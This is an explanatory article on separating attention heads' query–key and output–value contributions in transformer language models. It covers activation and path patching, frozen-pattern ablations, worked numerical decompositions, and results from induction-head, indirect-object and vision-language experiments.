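# Separating where attention heads look from what they copy: path-patching experiments on query–key and output–value contributions

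## How an attention head chooses what to read and what to write

A transformer language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In most models, each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model often used as a test case in this field, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

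Heads and MLPs add their output to the vector they read rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding (the model's initial vector for the token) and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

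### One head in full

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as a head receives it, leaving aside a normalisation step (layer norm) that rescales the vector first. The head computes a query for the position that does the reading, and a key and a value for each position $j$ that it can read, which in these models means position $i$ itself and all earlier ones:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

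The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

(Working models also divide the scores by a constant.) The weights $A_{ij}$ form the head's attention pattern. With them the head takes a weighted sum of the values, and an output matrix maps the result back to the size of the residual stream:

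$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The four matrices work in pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the head's output only through the scores, so they make up the query–key (QK) part, which produces the attention pattern. $W_V$ and $W_O$ make up the output–value (OV) part, which determines what the head takes from each position and what it writes. Elhage and colleagues therefore observe that the choice of tokens to read from is separable from what the head takes from them and how it writes that information. The later experiments rely on this observation.

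A head can give a token a large attention weight and still move little information from it. Elhage and colleagues note that when nothing in the text matches, heads sometimes attend to a default token whose value vector is small. They therefore multiply each weight by the length of the token's value vector when they plot attention.

Once the attention pattern is fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its values. If the value at position $j$ changes by $\Delta v_j$, the output at position $i$ changes by exactly $W_O A_{ij} \Delta v_j$, whatever the other values are. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one attention layer and no MLPs. They imagine running it twice, saving the attention patterns from the first run and imposing them on the second. The logits in the second run are then a linear function of the input tokens. In a full model, linearity is guaranteed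 only up to the head's own output, because later MLPs and layer norms are not linear.

Attention weights don't change linearly with the QK scores. Suppose a head can read two positions with equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.50. Raising the first score by 1 increases its weight to 0.73, raising it by 1 again gives 0.88, and a third increase gives 0.95. Each increase adds less attention than the last, and the added attention is taken from the other position. The score is itself the product of a query and a key, so the effect of changing the query also depends on the keys.

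In a model with several layers, $x_i$ already contains what earlier heads wrote, so an earlier head can influence a later one through its queries, keys or values. Changes to the queries or keys affect where the later head reads, while changes to the values affect what it copies. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, are a simple example of influence through keys. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how one head copies information about each token into the next position. When a token A appears again, a head in a later layer can use this information to find the position after the earlier A and copy the token B from it. The first head affects the prediction of B only through the later head's attention.

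### Swapping activations between two prompts

Researchers measure how much a particular answer depends on a particular head by intervening on the model while it runs, most often with activation patching. Matrices and attention plots don't measure this. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the donor run) and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt (the recipient run) and overwrites one activation with the stored one. The rest of the run proceeds as usual, and the experimenter records how much the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Repeating the procedure for every layer or head shows which components matter.

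The pair of prompts limits what such a map can show. Both prompts are in English and ask where a landmark is, so a component that responds only to these shared features behaves the same in both runs, and patching it has no effect. If the donor were the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would trace the language of the prompt instead of the landmark.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. In Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the patch carries activations from an intact prompt into an altered one, and the authors divide the change by the full gap between the two unpatched runs:

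$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it changed the answer completely to the donor's. Values can fall outside this range.

The best-known test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Averaged over 100,000 examples, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although its mean probability for the right name was only 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names and ignores the probability given to other words.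 Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* why this is useful. The model also has to work out that a name should come next, and the components that do so should raise both names' logits about equally, so their effects cancel in the difference. Zhang and Nanda also observed in their experiments that measuring probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

Nanda points out that an intervention can score 50% recovery without transferring anything. If the two prompts are mirror images, with a logit difference of $x$ in one and $-x$ in the other, removing any preference between the names brings the difference to zero, which is halfway between the two.

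The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Inserting activations from the intact prompt into the altered one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while the reverse tests whether the original activations are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that these tests can give different results. If an output requires both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the output, yet damaging A alone breaks it. If either is enough, restoring A works and damaging A has no effect. Wang and colleagues found something close to the second case in GPT-2 small. When they removed the three main heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

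Removing a component in this way is called ablation, and the result depends on what the experimenter puts in its place. The simplest choice is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average activation as a kind of constant. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score answers, keeps zero ablation for cases without a contrasting prompt, with a warning that this method takes the model outside its normal range of activations.

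Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In the original sentences one name always recurs, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name recurs, which the task depends on. A third option is to use the activation from a single other prompt, which is the same as activation patching.

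The method used to corrupt a prompt affects what an experiment shows about attention. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods on the sentences about Mary and John. One adds random noise to the embedding of the repeated name, and the other replaces that name with the second name in the sentence. An early head in GPT-2 small normally attends from the second mention of a name to the first, but this attention largely disappeared under noise. After a swap, the heads that copy the answer kept their usual attention patterns, with the roles of the two names exchanged. Noise can therefore shift attention in ways that have little to do with the fact under study.

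### Patching one route at a time

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. If a patched head changes the answer, it may have written to the output directly, or it may have changed the attention of a later head, and the logit difference alone cannot tell these apart. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate such routes. It changes what one component, the sender, passes to a chosen receiver, and leaves the sender's other routes alone. Their procedure takes four runs of the model:

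1. Run the model on the donor prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the recipient prompt and store those as well.
3. Run the recipient prompt again with the sender's output taken from the donor and every other head's output held at its stored recipient value. MLPs and layer norms compute afresh. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the recipient prompt a last time, overwriting only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver computes normally, and the change in logit difference measures the importance of the route.

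Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every path from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Paths through MLPs remain, so "direct" in these experiments means only that no other attention head lies between sender and receiver.

The receiver can be the final residual stream, in which case patching measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. It can also be the query, key or value input of a later head. These inputs are computed separately from the residual stream, so the experimenter can give the later head the query it would have had if the sender had run on the donor prompt, while leaving its keys and values unchanged. This changes the head's attention weights but not the values they combine. Patching the value input instead changes those values and leaves the attention weights unchanged.

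Wang and colleagues used the query version to find out what directs the attention of the Name Mover Heads, their term for the heads that copy the answer. With donor sentences containing three random names, they patched the route from each earlier head to the Name Movers' queries at the last position. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 each produced a significant drop in logit difference. Patching all four at once moved the Name Movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John". This is good evidence that the route through attention matters, but it does not measure how much of the total effect passes through that route. Wang and colleagues did not run the matching experiment on the Name Movers' values, which appeared to just copy the names. They also set the keys aside, arguing that a name so early in the sentence would carry little information about the task.

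In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method from one sender and one receiver to any set of paths. They rewrote the model so that each path from input to output had its own copy of the prompt. The paths hypothesized to be important received the original prompt, and all the others received a different one. The closer the output stays to the intact model's output, the more of the behaviour the hypothesized paths explain.

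### Different tokens or different content

Two of the prompt pairs above show why it is worth measuring the QK and OV parts separately. If "Colosseum" and "Louvre" take up the same number of tokens, the landmark occupies the same positions in both prompts. A head at the end of the sentence could read those positions with identical attention weights in both runs and still write something different, because the vectors there differ. In Nanda's version of the name task, both prompts begin "When John and Mary went to the store" and differ only in whether John or Mary then gives the bag. Each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, so the vectors at the first two names are the same in both runs. A head that copies one of these names to the end can therefore change what it takes from them only by changing its attention weights.

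Many prompt pairs change both a head's attention weights and the content it reads, and patching the head's whole output transfers both changes together. Narrower interventions separate them by inserting only the attention pattern or only the values, or by freezing the patterns while the rest of the model changes. These interventions aim to measure how much of a change in the answer comes from reading different tokens and how much comes from reading different content when the prompt changes.

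## The interventions that separate the two parts

When a head's output differs between two prompts, an experimenter can measure how much of the difference comes from that head's own attention pattern. An experimenter can also measure how much of an early component's effect on the answer passes through the attention patterns of later heads. The two measurements are easy to confuse, but they can give opposite results. In the idealised pair of induction heads, the earlier head always attends to the preceding token. If two prompts have the same length but different words, its pattern is the same in both, so its output changes only because the values change. Yet the earlier head's whole effect on the prediction passes through the later head's attention pattern.

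### Four versions of one head's output

For one head at one position, write the weighted sum of values as a function of the attention pattern $A$ and the set $V$ of value vectors that the head can read:

$$y(A, V) = \sum_j A_j v_j$$

Leaving out the output matrix $W_O$, which is linear and doesn't affect the argument, a head's output is $y(A, V) = AV$, where $A$ is its attention pattern and $V$ its values. The recipient run has output $y(A^0, V^0)$, and the donor run has output $y(A^1, V^1)$. A pattern patch inserts the donor's attention pattern but keeps the recipient's values, giving $y(A^1, V^0)$. A value patch inserts the donor's values but keeps the recipient's pattern, giving $y(A^0, V^1)$. An output patch inserts the donor's whole head output, $y(A^1, V^1)$, so pattern and values change together.

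Now write each donor quantity as the recipient's quantity plus a change: $A^1_j = A^0_j + \Delta A_j$ and $v^1_j = v^0_j + \Delta v_j$. Multiplying out gives the total change in the head's output:

$$y(A^1, V^1) - y(A^0, V^0) = \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, v^0_j}_{\text{pattern term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j A^0_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{value term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{interaction term}}$$

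A pattern patch on the recipient measures the pattern term, and a value patch measures the value term. The interaction term is the remainder, and computing it takes all four outputs:

$$y(A^1, V^1) - y(A^1, V^0) - y(A^0, V^1) + y(A^0, V^0)$$

Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, derive the same three terms for simultaneous edits to a head's keys and values. The interaction term measures how much a change in the head's attention weights alters the effect of a value edit.

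A position contributes to the interaction only if its weight and its value both change. In Nanda's version of the name task, the values at the first two names are the same in both runs, so those positions contribute nothing. If every value changes by the same vector, the interaction is zero, because the weights sum to one in both runs and so their changes sum to zero.

Suppose a head can read two positions, and each value is a single number. In the recipient run, the pattern is (0.2, 0.8) and the values are (1, −1). In the donor run, the pattern is (0.9, 0.1) and the values are (3, −1). The four outputs are:

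| | Recipient values (1, −1) | Donor values (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient pattern (0.2, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Donor pattern (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The total change is 3.2. Inserting the donor's pattern into the recipient run raises the output from −0.6 to 0.8, so the pattern term is 1.4, or 44% of the total. Inserting the donor's values raises it from −0.6 to −0.2, so the value term is 0.4. The interaction accounts for the remaining 1.4.

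An experimenter could also start from the donor run and put the recipient's pattern into it. The output then falls from 2.6 to −0.2, a loss of 2.8, or 88% of the total.

Both percentages are correct. The change in pattern moves 0.7 of the attention from the second position to the first. The recipient's two values are 2 apart, so the move adds 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The donor's values are 4 apart, so the same move adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The 44% is the effect of the new pattern on the old content. The 88% is its effect on the new content, so it also includes the interaction term.

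The values' contribution also depends on the direction of patching. Their change accounts for 0.4 of the total (about 13%) when the experimenter patches the recipient, and 1.8 (56%) when the experimenter patches the donor. The pattern and value shares add up to about 56% in the first direction and 144% in the second, because the first sum omits the interaction and the second counts it twice. Averaging the two directions gives 2.1 for the pattern and 1.1 for the values, which add up to the total of 3.2. But the average divides the interaction equally between the two parts, which is a convention, since neither part produces any of the interaction alone.

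The interaction can also be negative. If the donor's values were (0, −1), the head would move its attention towards a position whose value had fallen. The pattern term would still be 1.4, but the total change would be only 0.5, so a pattern patch would show 280% recovery. Recovery above 100% can therefore arise inside a single head without experimental error.

The pattern's share depends less on the direction of the patch when the changes are small. Huang and colleagues show that when a joint edit to keys and values is scaled down, the leading part of the interaction shrinks with the square of the edit's strength, while the separate terms shrink roughly in proportion to it. In the example, reducing both the pattern change and the value change to a tenth of their size gives a pattern term of 0.14, a value term of 0.04 and an interaction of 0.014. The pattern's share is then 72% in one direction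 and 79% in the other, compared with 44% and 88% for the full-size changes. Swapping a name or a landmark is usually not a small change, so a report of a pattern's share needs to state the direction of the patch.

The experimenter can also fill the four cells of the table with logit differences from the same four runs. The interaction then includes any that arises in later layers, as well as the head's own. In tests on Qwen2.5 models, Huang and colleagues found that leaving out the head's own interaction raised their prediction error more than ninefold.

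### Changing queries, keys or single weights

A pattern patch usually inserts a complete set of weights for one reading position. Nanda also describes patching one weight at a time to show which connection between two tokens matters. The weights may then no longer sum to one, which could cause trouble if the head's average output is far from zero and later components rely on it as a constant. Renormalising avoids this problem but changes the weights the experimenter meant to leave alone. Another option is to patch the scores before the softmax. But adding a constant to all of a position's scores doesn't change its pattern, so a single score from another run may not be comparable if the two runs have different baselines.

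Replacing only the head's query, or only its keys, combines a query from one run with keys from the other, and the resulting attention pattern may not have occurred in either. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues used such mixtures in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) to study Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes both images and text. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the prompt asked a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The donor and recipient runs differed in both image and question, chosen so that each kind of transferred information would lead to a different letter.

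The interventions patched heads at the word that names the shape. With the donor's queries in eight heads, the model answered the donor's question about the recipient's image in 81.0% of cases. With the donor's image keys in eight heads, the model in 83.1% of cases looked for the shape named in the recipient's question where it had been in the donor's image, and gave the letter at that place in the recipient's image. With both queries and keys from the donor, it gave the letter in the recipient's image at the location of the donor's answer in 95.0% of cases. The attention pattern depended on both the queries, which specified the shape to find, and the keys, which specified where each shape was.

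By contrast, when 16 heads at the shape word read the donor's image values, the model kept its original answer in 95.4% of cases. The values could still have mattered because, according to Gandikota and colleagues, they carried the location of the panel, and a given panel has the same location in both images.

Gandikota and colleagues blocked attention to chosen tokens by setting their scores to the most negative number available, so that the softmax gave those tokens no weight and distributed the lost weight among the remaining tokens. A block therefore makes the head read more from the other tokens, whereas a frozen pattern keeps every weight at its stored value.

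### Ablation with frozen and recomputed patterns

All of these interventions act on a head's own pattern or values. Measuring how much of an earlier head's influence passes through later patterns takes two ablations of the same head. Olsson and colleagues compare the methods, using a vector of zeros in place of the head's output:

1. Run the intact model and store every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the head's output set to zero, and let all later layers compute normally. This is the recomputed run, in which later queries, keys and values can all change.
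3. Run it a third time with the head's output set to zero, but force every attention pattern to its stored value from the intact run. This is the frozen-pattern run, in which later heads can respond only through their values.

The damage in the recomputed run minus the damage in the frozen-pattern run is the effect of letting later attention patterns change once the head is removed. In the idealised induction pair, removing the earlier head does full damage to the prediction in the recomputed run but none in the frozen-pattern run, because there the later head keeps its original pattern.

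In the frozen-pattern run, the ablated head's output can still reach the logits directly, pass through MLPs, or change the values that later heads read. Olsson and colleagues point out that ablation with frozen patterns is equivalent to subtracting every term that contains the head from the logits only if the model has no MLPs.

A further run can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through later components. *Successor Heads* (2023) measures the direct effect by running the whole model normally, then replacing the head's output with its ablated version only in the final residual stream. Subtracting this direct effect from the damage in the frozen-pattern run leaves the effect that travels through later values and MLPs. Subtracting the damage in the frozen-pattern run from the damage in the recomputed run leaves the effect that depends on changed attention patterns,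 including effects that reach a later head's queries or keys through an MLP.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares the two ablations and reports similar results, so whether later attention patterns could change made little difference in that study. The patterns may still have changed. Helpful and harmful changes may have cancelled out, or attention may have moved between tokens with similar values.

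An ablation can even do more damage when patterns are frozen. Nanda observes that when a Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small is removed, the backup heads seem to take over by adjusting their attention patterns. Freezing the patterns would block this response. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the intact model, 1.0 after an ablation with frozen patterns and 2.5 after one with recomputed patterns. Removing the head lowers the logit difference by 2.0 with frozen patterns but by only 0.5 with recomputed ones, because the changed patterns restore 1.5. The patterns' contribution would then be −1.5, or −300% of the total effect of 0.5. This would mean that later heads compensated for the ablation, not that the patterns were unimportant.

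### Replay and freezing

The same comparison works for any intervention, such as a patched head or a vector added to the residual stream. In freezing, the experimenter makes the edit but holds later attention patterns at their values from the unedited run. This blocks only the pattern changes, so it tests whether the effect needs them. In replay, the experimenter stores the attention patterns from the edited run and inserts them into an otherwise unedited run, which tests whether the changed patterns are enough to produce the effect.

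In the numerical example, suppose the recipient's pattern and values come from a later head before an edit, and the donor's come from the same head after it. Replay inserts only the new pattern and produces 1.4 of the 3.2 change. Freezing keeps the old pattern, so 0.4 of the change remains and 2.8 disappears. One experimenter could report that the changed pattern reproduces 44% of the effect, and another that freezing the pattern removes 88% of it. These results again differ by the interaction term.

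These quantities have names in causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. If the later head's pattern is the mediator, replay measures the natural indirect effect, the change from giving the mediator its new value while everything else stays as it was. The effect that remains when the pattern is frozen is the natural direct effect. The two add up to the total effect only if there is no interaction. In the example they are 1.4 and 0.4, and the total is 3.2.

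Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to transformer language models in 2020. They intervened on individual neurons and attention heads to find which ones carried the effect of a change in the prompt to the model's output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of replacing "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that", which changes the model's continuation from "she" to "he". They also connect path patching to causal mediation analysis, in which the effect of a chosen set of paths is called a path-specific effect.

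"Direct" has several meanings in this work. In *Successor Heads*, a head's direct effect is only what it adds to the final residual stream. Path patching also counts routes through MLPs as direct. When attention patterns are the mediator, a direct effect includes every route that avoids those patterns, even routes through the values of later heads.

Gandikota and colleagues ran experiments similar to replay and freezing on their image task. Patching the outputs of 16 heads at the shape word made the model give the letter at the donor's location in 85.9% of cases. The model produces its answer later, at a colon, so the researchers looked for heads that carried the location there and found 16, which they call relay heads. When they let only the relay heads read the values the patch had changed at the shape word, in an otherwise unedited run, the answer moved to the donor's location in 89.0%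 of cases. When they kept the patch but made the relay heads read the original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases.

A second group of 32 heads, the gaze heads, then reads the letter from the image. When the researchers kept the patch but held these heads' queries at their original values, the original answer returned in 98.4% of cases. When they held the queries of random heads instead, the answer still moved to the donor's location in 86.5% of cases. The image comes before the question in the prompt, so the patch at the shape word can't affect the image keys. Holding the queries should therefore keep the gaze heads' relative attention to the panels close to what it was before the patch.

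The influence of the patched heads thus travels first through the relay heads' values and then through the gaze heads' queries. Freezing only the relay heads' patterns should leave most of the effect in place, while freezing the gaze heads' patterns should block it. Freezing all later patterns would also block the effect, and the experimenter might conclude that it travels entirely through attention patterns, although values carry it in the first step.

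### Which heads, positions and patterns to hold fixed

Testing heads one at a time can miss an effect that several of them share. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. With five such heads, replaying the changed patterns of any three would reproduce the whole effect, while freezing the patterns of any two would change nothing. Other heads can also compensate when only one head's pattern is frozen. Freezing every head's pattern prevents this, but it may also block pattern changes unrelated to the route under study.

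The number of heads patched is part of the result. Gandikota and colleagues ranked all 1,152 heads by the effect of patching each one alone, then patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on together. For most patches, they chose the smallest set that worked in at least 80% of cases and tested it on new pairs of prompts. As a control, they patched the same number of random heads from the same layers. At the shape word, patching 16 random heads moved the answer to the donor's location in at most 0.1% of cases, so disturbing 16 heads does not by itself explain the effect.

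The choice of which positions to freeze raises a similar problem. A head has a separate set of attention weights for each query position, and an experimenter may freeze only those at the last position. Heads at earlier positions can still attend differently and write different content into the residual stream, which reaches the last position as changed values. Freezing the patterns at all positions would attribute the same effect to attention instead.

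In the image task, much of the information can pass through intermediate positions. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the gaze heads' attention to the image at the colon, the model still gave its original answer in 88.2% of cases. When they also blocked it at the tokens between the shape word and the colon, this fell to 2.6%. Patching values gave a similar pattern. Patching the values that the relay heads read from all earlier tokens moved the answer to the donor's location in 87.5% of cases. Patching only those at the shape word did so in 47.3%, and patching only those at the question mark in 9.9%. No other single token exceeded 0.2%. The single-token rates add up to well below 87.5%, although success rates for a changed answer need not add up even when the underlying changes in the logits do.

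The experimenter also has to decide whose pattern to store, because a pattern's measured importance depends on the pattern that replaces it. In the numerical example, putting the recipient's pattern into the donor run removes 2.8 of the 3.2 change. Putting in an even pattern of (0.5, 0.5) gives an output of 1.0 and removes only 1.6, or 50%.

A frozen attention pattern still depends on the prompt that produced it. If a head attends to the one relevant name in a sentence, freezing its pattern preserves that selection. A frozen-pattern run can therefore show that an edit works without changing the patterns further, but not that the model could do the task without attention that depends on the text.

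Testing that stronger claim would require a pattern that stays the same for every input. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, built models with such patterns to reduce the computation needed for training. Halfway through training, they selected heads whose patterns varied little between texts and replaced those patterns with fixed ones fitted to the averages. The values still depended on the text. Replacing a quarter of the heads in a model with 124 million parameters raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.77%. Choosing the same number of heads at random within each layer nearly doubled the increase. Some heads can therefore perform most of their function with a fixed pattern, but these models kept training after the replacement and could adapt to it, which a model in a patching experiment cannot do.

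Moving a pattern from one prompt to another also requires the tokens to line up. A stored pattern assigns a weight to each numbered position, so one extra token in the donor prompt can make the weights point to the wrong words. Gandikota and colleagues used prompts that matched token by token. Matching the prompts also helped with their query patches, because Qwen3-VL rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, and those angles were the same in both runs. Huang and colleagues caution that shifting the position of stored keys differs from reordering a prompt, since reordering also changes what earlier layers compute, while the shift leaves the content of the keys unchanged.

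Even in prompts of equal length, the model may do the same step at different token positions. "Colosseum" and "Eiffel Tower" both take four tokens in Nanda's example, but he speculates that the model recognises the first landmark at its third token and the second at its fourth. If so, a donor pattern that attends to the fourth token might select the wrong position in the Colosseum prompt. The patch could then fail even though the model uses the same kind of head for both landmarks.

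### Heads that share keys and values

The definitions so far are for models in which each head has its own query, key and value. *PeekKV* (2026) notes that most open-weight models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, now use grouped-query attention. In these models, several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which reduces the memory needed to generate text. According to *QK-Wanda* (2026), each layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key/value heads, so every group of four query heads shares the same keys and values.

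When four query heads share the same keys and values, overwriting a stored key changes the scores of all four, and overwriting a stored value changes what all four can copy. An experiment that appears to test one head would therefore test the whole group. Replacing one head's query or finished attention pattern avoids this problem, because each query head computes its own pattern.

To patch keys for a single head, Gandikota and colleagues recompute that head's scores separately. They multiply the recipient's query for the head by the donor's keys for the chosen tokens and replace the old scores with the results. The softmax then produces a new attention pattern for this head, which the model applies to the recipient's values. The stored keys don't change, so the other three heads in the group keep their original patterns.

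For a value patch, they change the head's output after it has read the values. If $S$ is the set of chosen tokens, the new output (before multiplication by $W_O$) is

$$y' = y + \sum_{j \in S} A_j \left(v_j^{\text{new}} - v_j\right)$$

The weights $A_j$ come from the recipient. For this head, the formula gives the same result as replacing the values at those tokens, but it leaves the stored values that the other heads use unchanged.

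Shared keys and values also complicate experiments that swap weights instead of activations. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) move weights from a specially trained model into its base model to find where training stored a new ability. For attention heads, they replace only the query and output weights, because other heads may share the key and value weights. The method can therefore detect a change in what a head looks for or how it writes its result, but it doesn't test changes to the shared keys and values.

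## Early results: repeated text and indirect objects in small models

In 2022, two groups traced simple behaviours from one attention head to the next. Olsson and colleagues studied how models continue repeated text, and Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John" as the indirect object. Later researchers refined Olsson and colleagues' account and tested it on models with billions of parameters. Wang and colleagues' task is still a standard test case. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it with GPT-2 small.

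### How two heads continue a repeated phrase

In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy" when the prompt is just the token "N". When the prompt is "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model assigns a much higher probability to "athan", which followed "N" earlier in the text.

The smallest circuit that can do this is the pair of heads introduced earlier. After the previous-token head acts, the key at "athan" represents that "N" came before it. The induction head's query at the second "N" matches this key, so the head attends strongly to "athan". Its OV part then copies "athan" and raises that token's logit.

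The induction head's two parts therefore use different information from the same position. Olsson and colleagues note that the attention pattern depends on what came before the attended token, and that the token's own identity is largely irrelevant to the pattern. The head's output does depend on that identity.

A single attention layer can't normally do this, because a head's scores depend only on the token doing the reading and the token it reads. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by training models whose keys blend each token's key with that of the token before it:

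$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary one-layer models gain little from a long context, but with mixed keys they made the same sharp improvement during training that deeper models make. Two-layer models made this improvement earlier with mixed keys than without them. Because the modification changes only the keys, these results are good evidence that ordinary one-layer models lack a key containing information about the previous token.

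Induction can also work through queries. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2, where an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position to the current token. The induction head then uses that position in its query to attend to the token after the previous copy. Freezing the induction head's attention pattern would block both mechanisms, but patching its keys would affect only the one that works through keys.

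### Why Olsson and colleagues kept the attention patterns

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know how much each head contributes to in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as the text gets longer. They measured this improvement as the difference between the average loss (prediction error) at the 500th token and at the 50th. After this gap widened early in training, it was about 0.4 nats in models of very different sizes.

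Their published results come from what they call a pattern-preserving ablation, which sets a head's output to zero but keeps every attention pattern from the intact run. In a full ablation, the model recomputes later patterns.

They justify freezing the attention patterns for models that have only attention layers. Apart from a final rescaling, the logits in such a model are a sum of one term for each head and one term that depends only on the current token. The token term can't contribute to in-context learning, so the heads must account for all of it. With the patterns frozen, an ablation subtracts a head's contribution from this nearly linear sum. A full ablation, which lets the patterns change, would also include the effect of later heads attending to different tokens.

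Full ablation can also count the same contribution twice. Suppose the idealised pair of heads reduces the loss by 0.4 and neither head does anything else. Full ablation of either head raises the loss by 0.4, so the two effects add up to 0.8, twice what the pair contributes. Pattern-preserving ablation gives 0.4 for the induction head and 0 for the previous-token head, because the induction head still attends to the right token. A near-zero score for a previous-token head under pattern-preserving ablation therefore doesn't show that the model could do without it.

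The ablations covered models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer, at many points during training. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so damaging the model's ability to use general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute.

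They treat the results for small models with MLPs as only suggestive. An MLP might depend on two heads but work reasonably well with one, or removing a head might shift the input of some neurons enough to break them, even if the head had no meaningful role. They did not ablate heads in their largest models, because the compute required grows faster than model size.

In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a direct test of the attention patterns. His group replaced a head's attention pattern in two-layer models with an idealised, handwritten version, and measured how much of the loss difference caused by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%,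 and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

These percentages apply only to the QK part, since each head kept its own values. The previous-token head can use the same attention pattern for every text, while the induction head needs a pattern that depends on the text. The simple rule for finding a repeated token describes most but not all of the induction head's pattern.

### Testing which information reaches the induction heads

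Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to study the gap between the simple account and a real model. Their model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Its queries and keys received position information, but its values did not. They identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. Their data were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out web texts.

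As a baseline, they fed a different, randomly chosen text into every path through the two induction heads. This changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, ignoring sign. They then restored the original text on the paths that a hypothesis treats as important. A score of 100% means the loss on every token returned to its original value, and 0% means the hypothesis did no better than the baseline.

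They began with three hypotheses, one for each input of the induction heads:

- The value input needs only the token at the attended position, without anything from first-layer heads.
- The query input needs only the current token, again without first-layer heads.
- The key input needs only what the previous-token head writes.

Each test restricted one input and left the other two intact. When a fourth test restricted all three at once, the simple account of induction explained just 28.2%.

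The first refinement followed from the attention patterns, in which some first-layer heads attend heavily to their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of the token there. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allowed this copy into the queries and values. For the keys, they let the token before the attended one arrive through any first-layer head, but removed all earlier tokens.

| Explained share | Value input | Query input | Key input | All three |
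|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial hypotheses | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| After the first refinement | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The value and query scores rose considerably, but the key score barely changed. This suggested that the keys carried information from tokens further back, and another first-layer head did attend to several recent tokens. The next version let the induction heads match up to three tokens instead of one. The score for queries and keys together rose from 52.5% to 59.5%, and the score for all three inputs rose to 55.2%.

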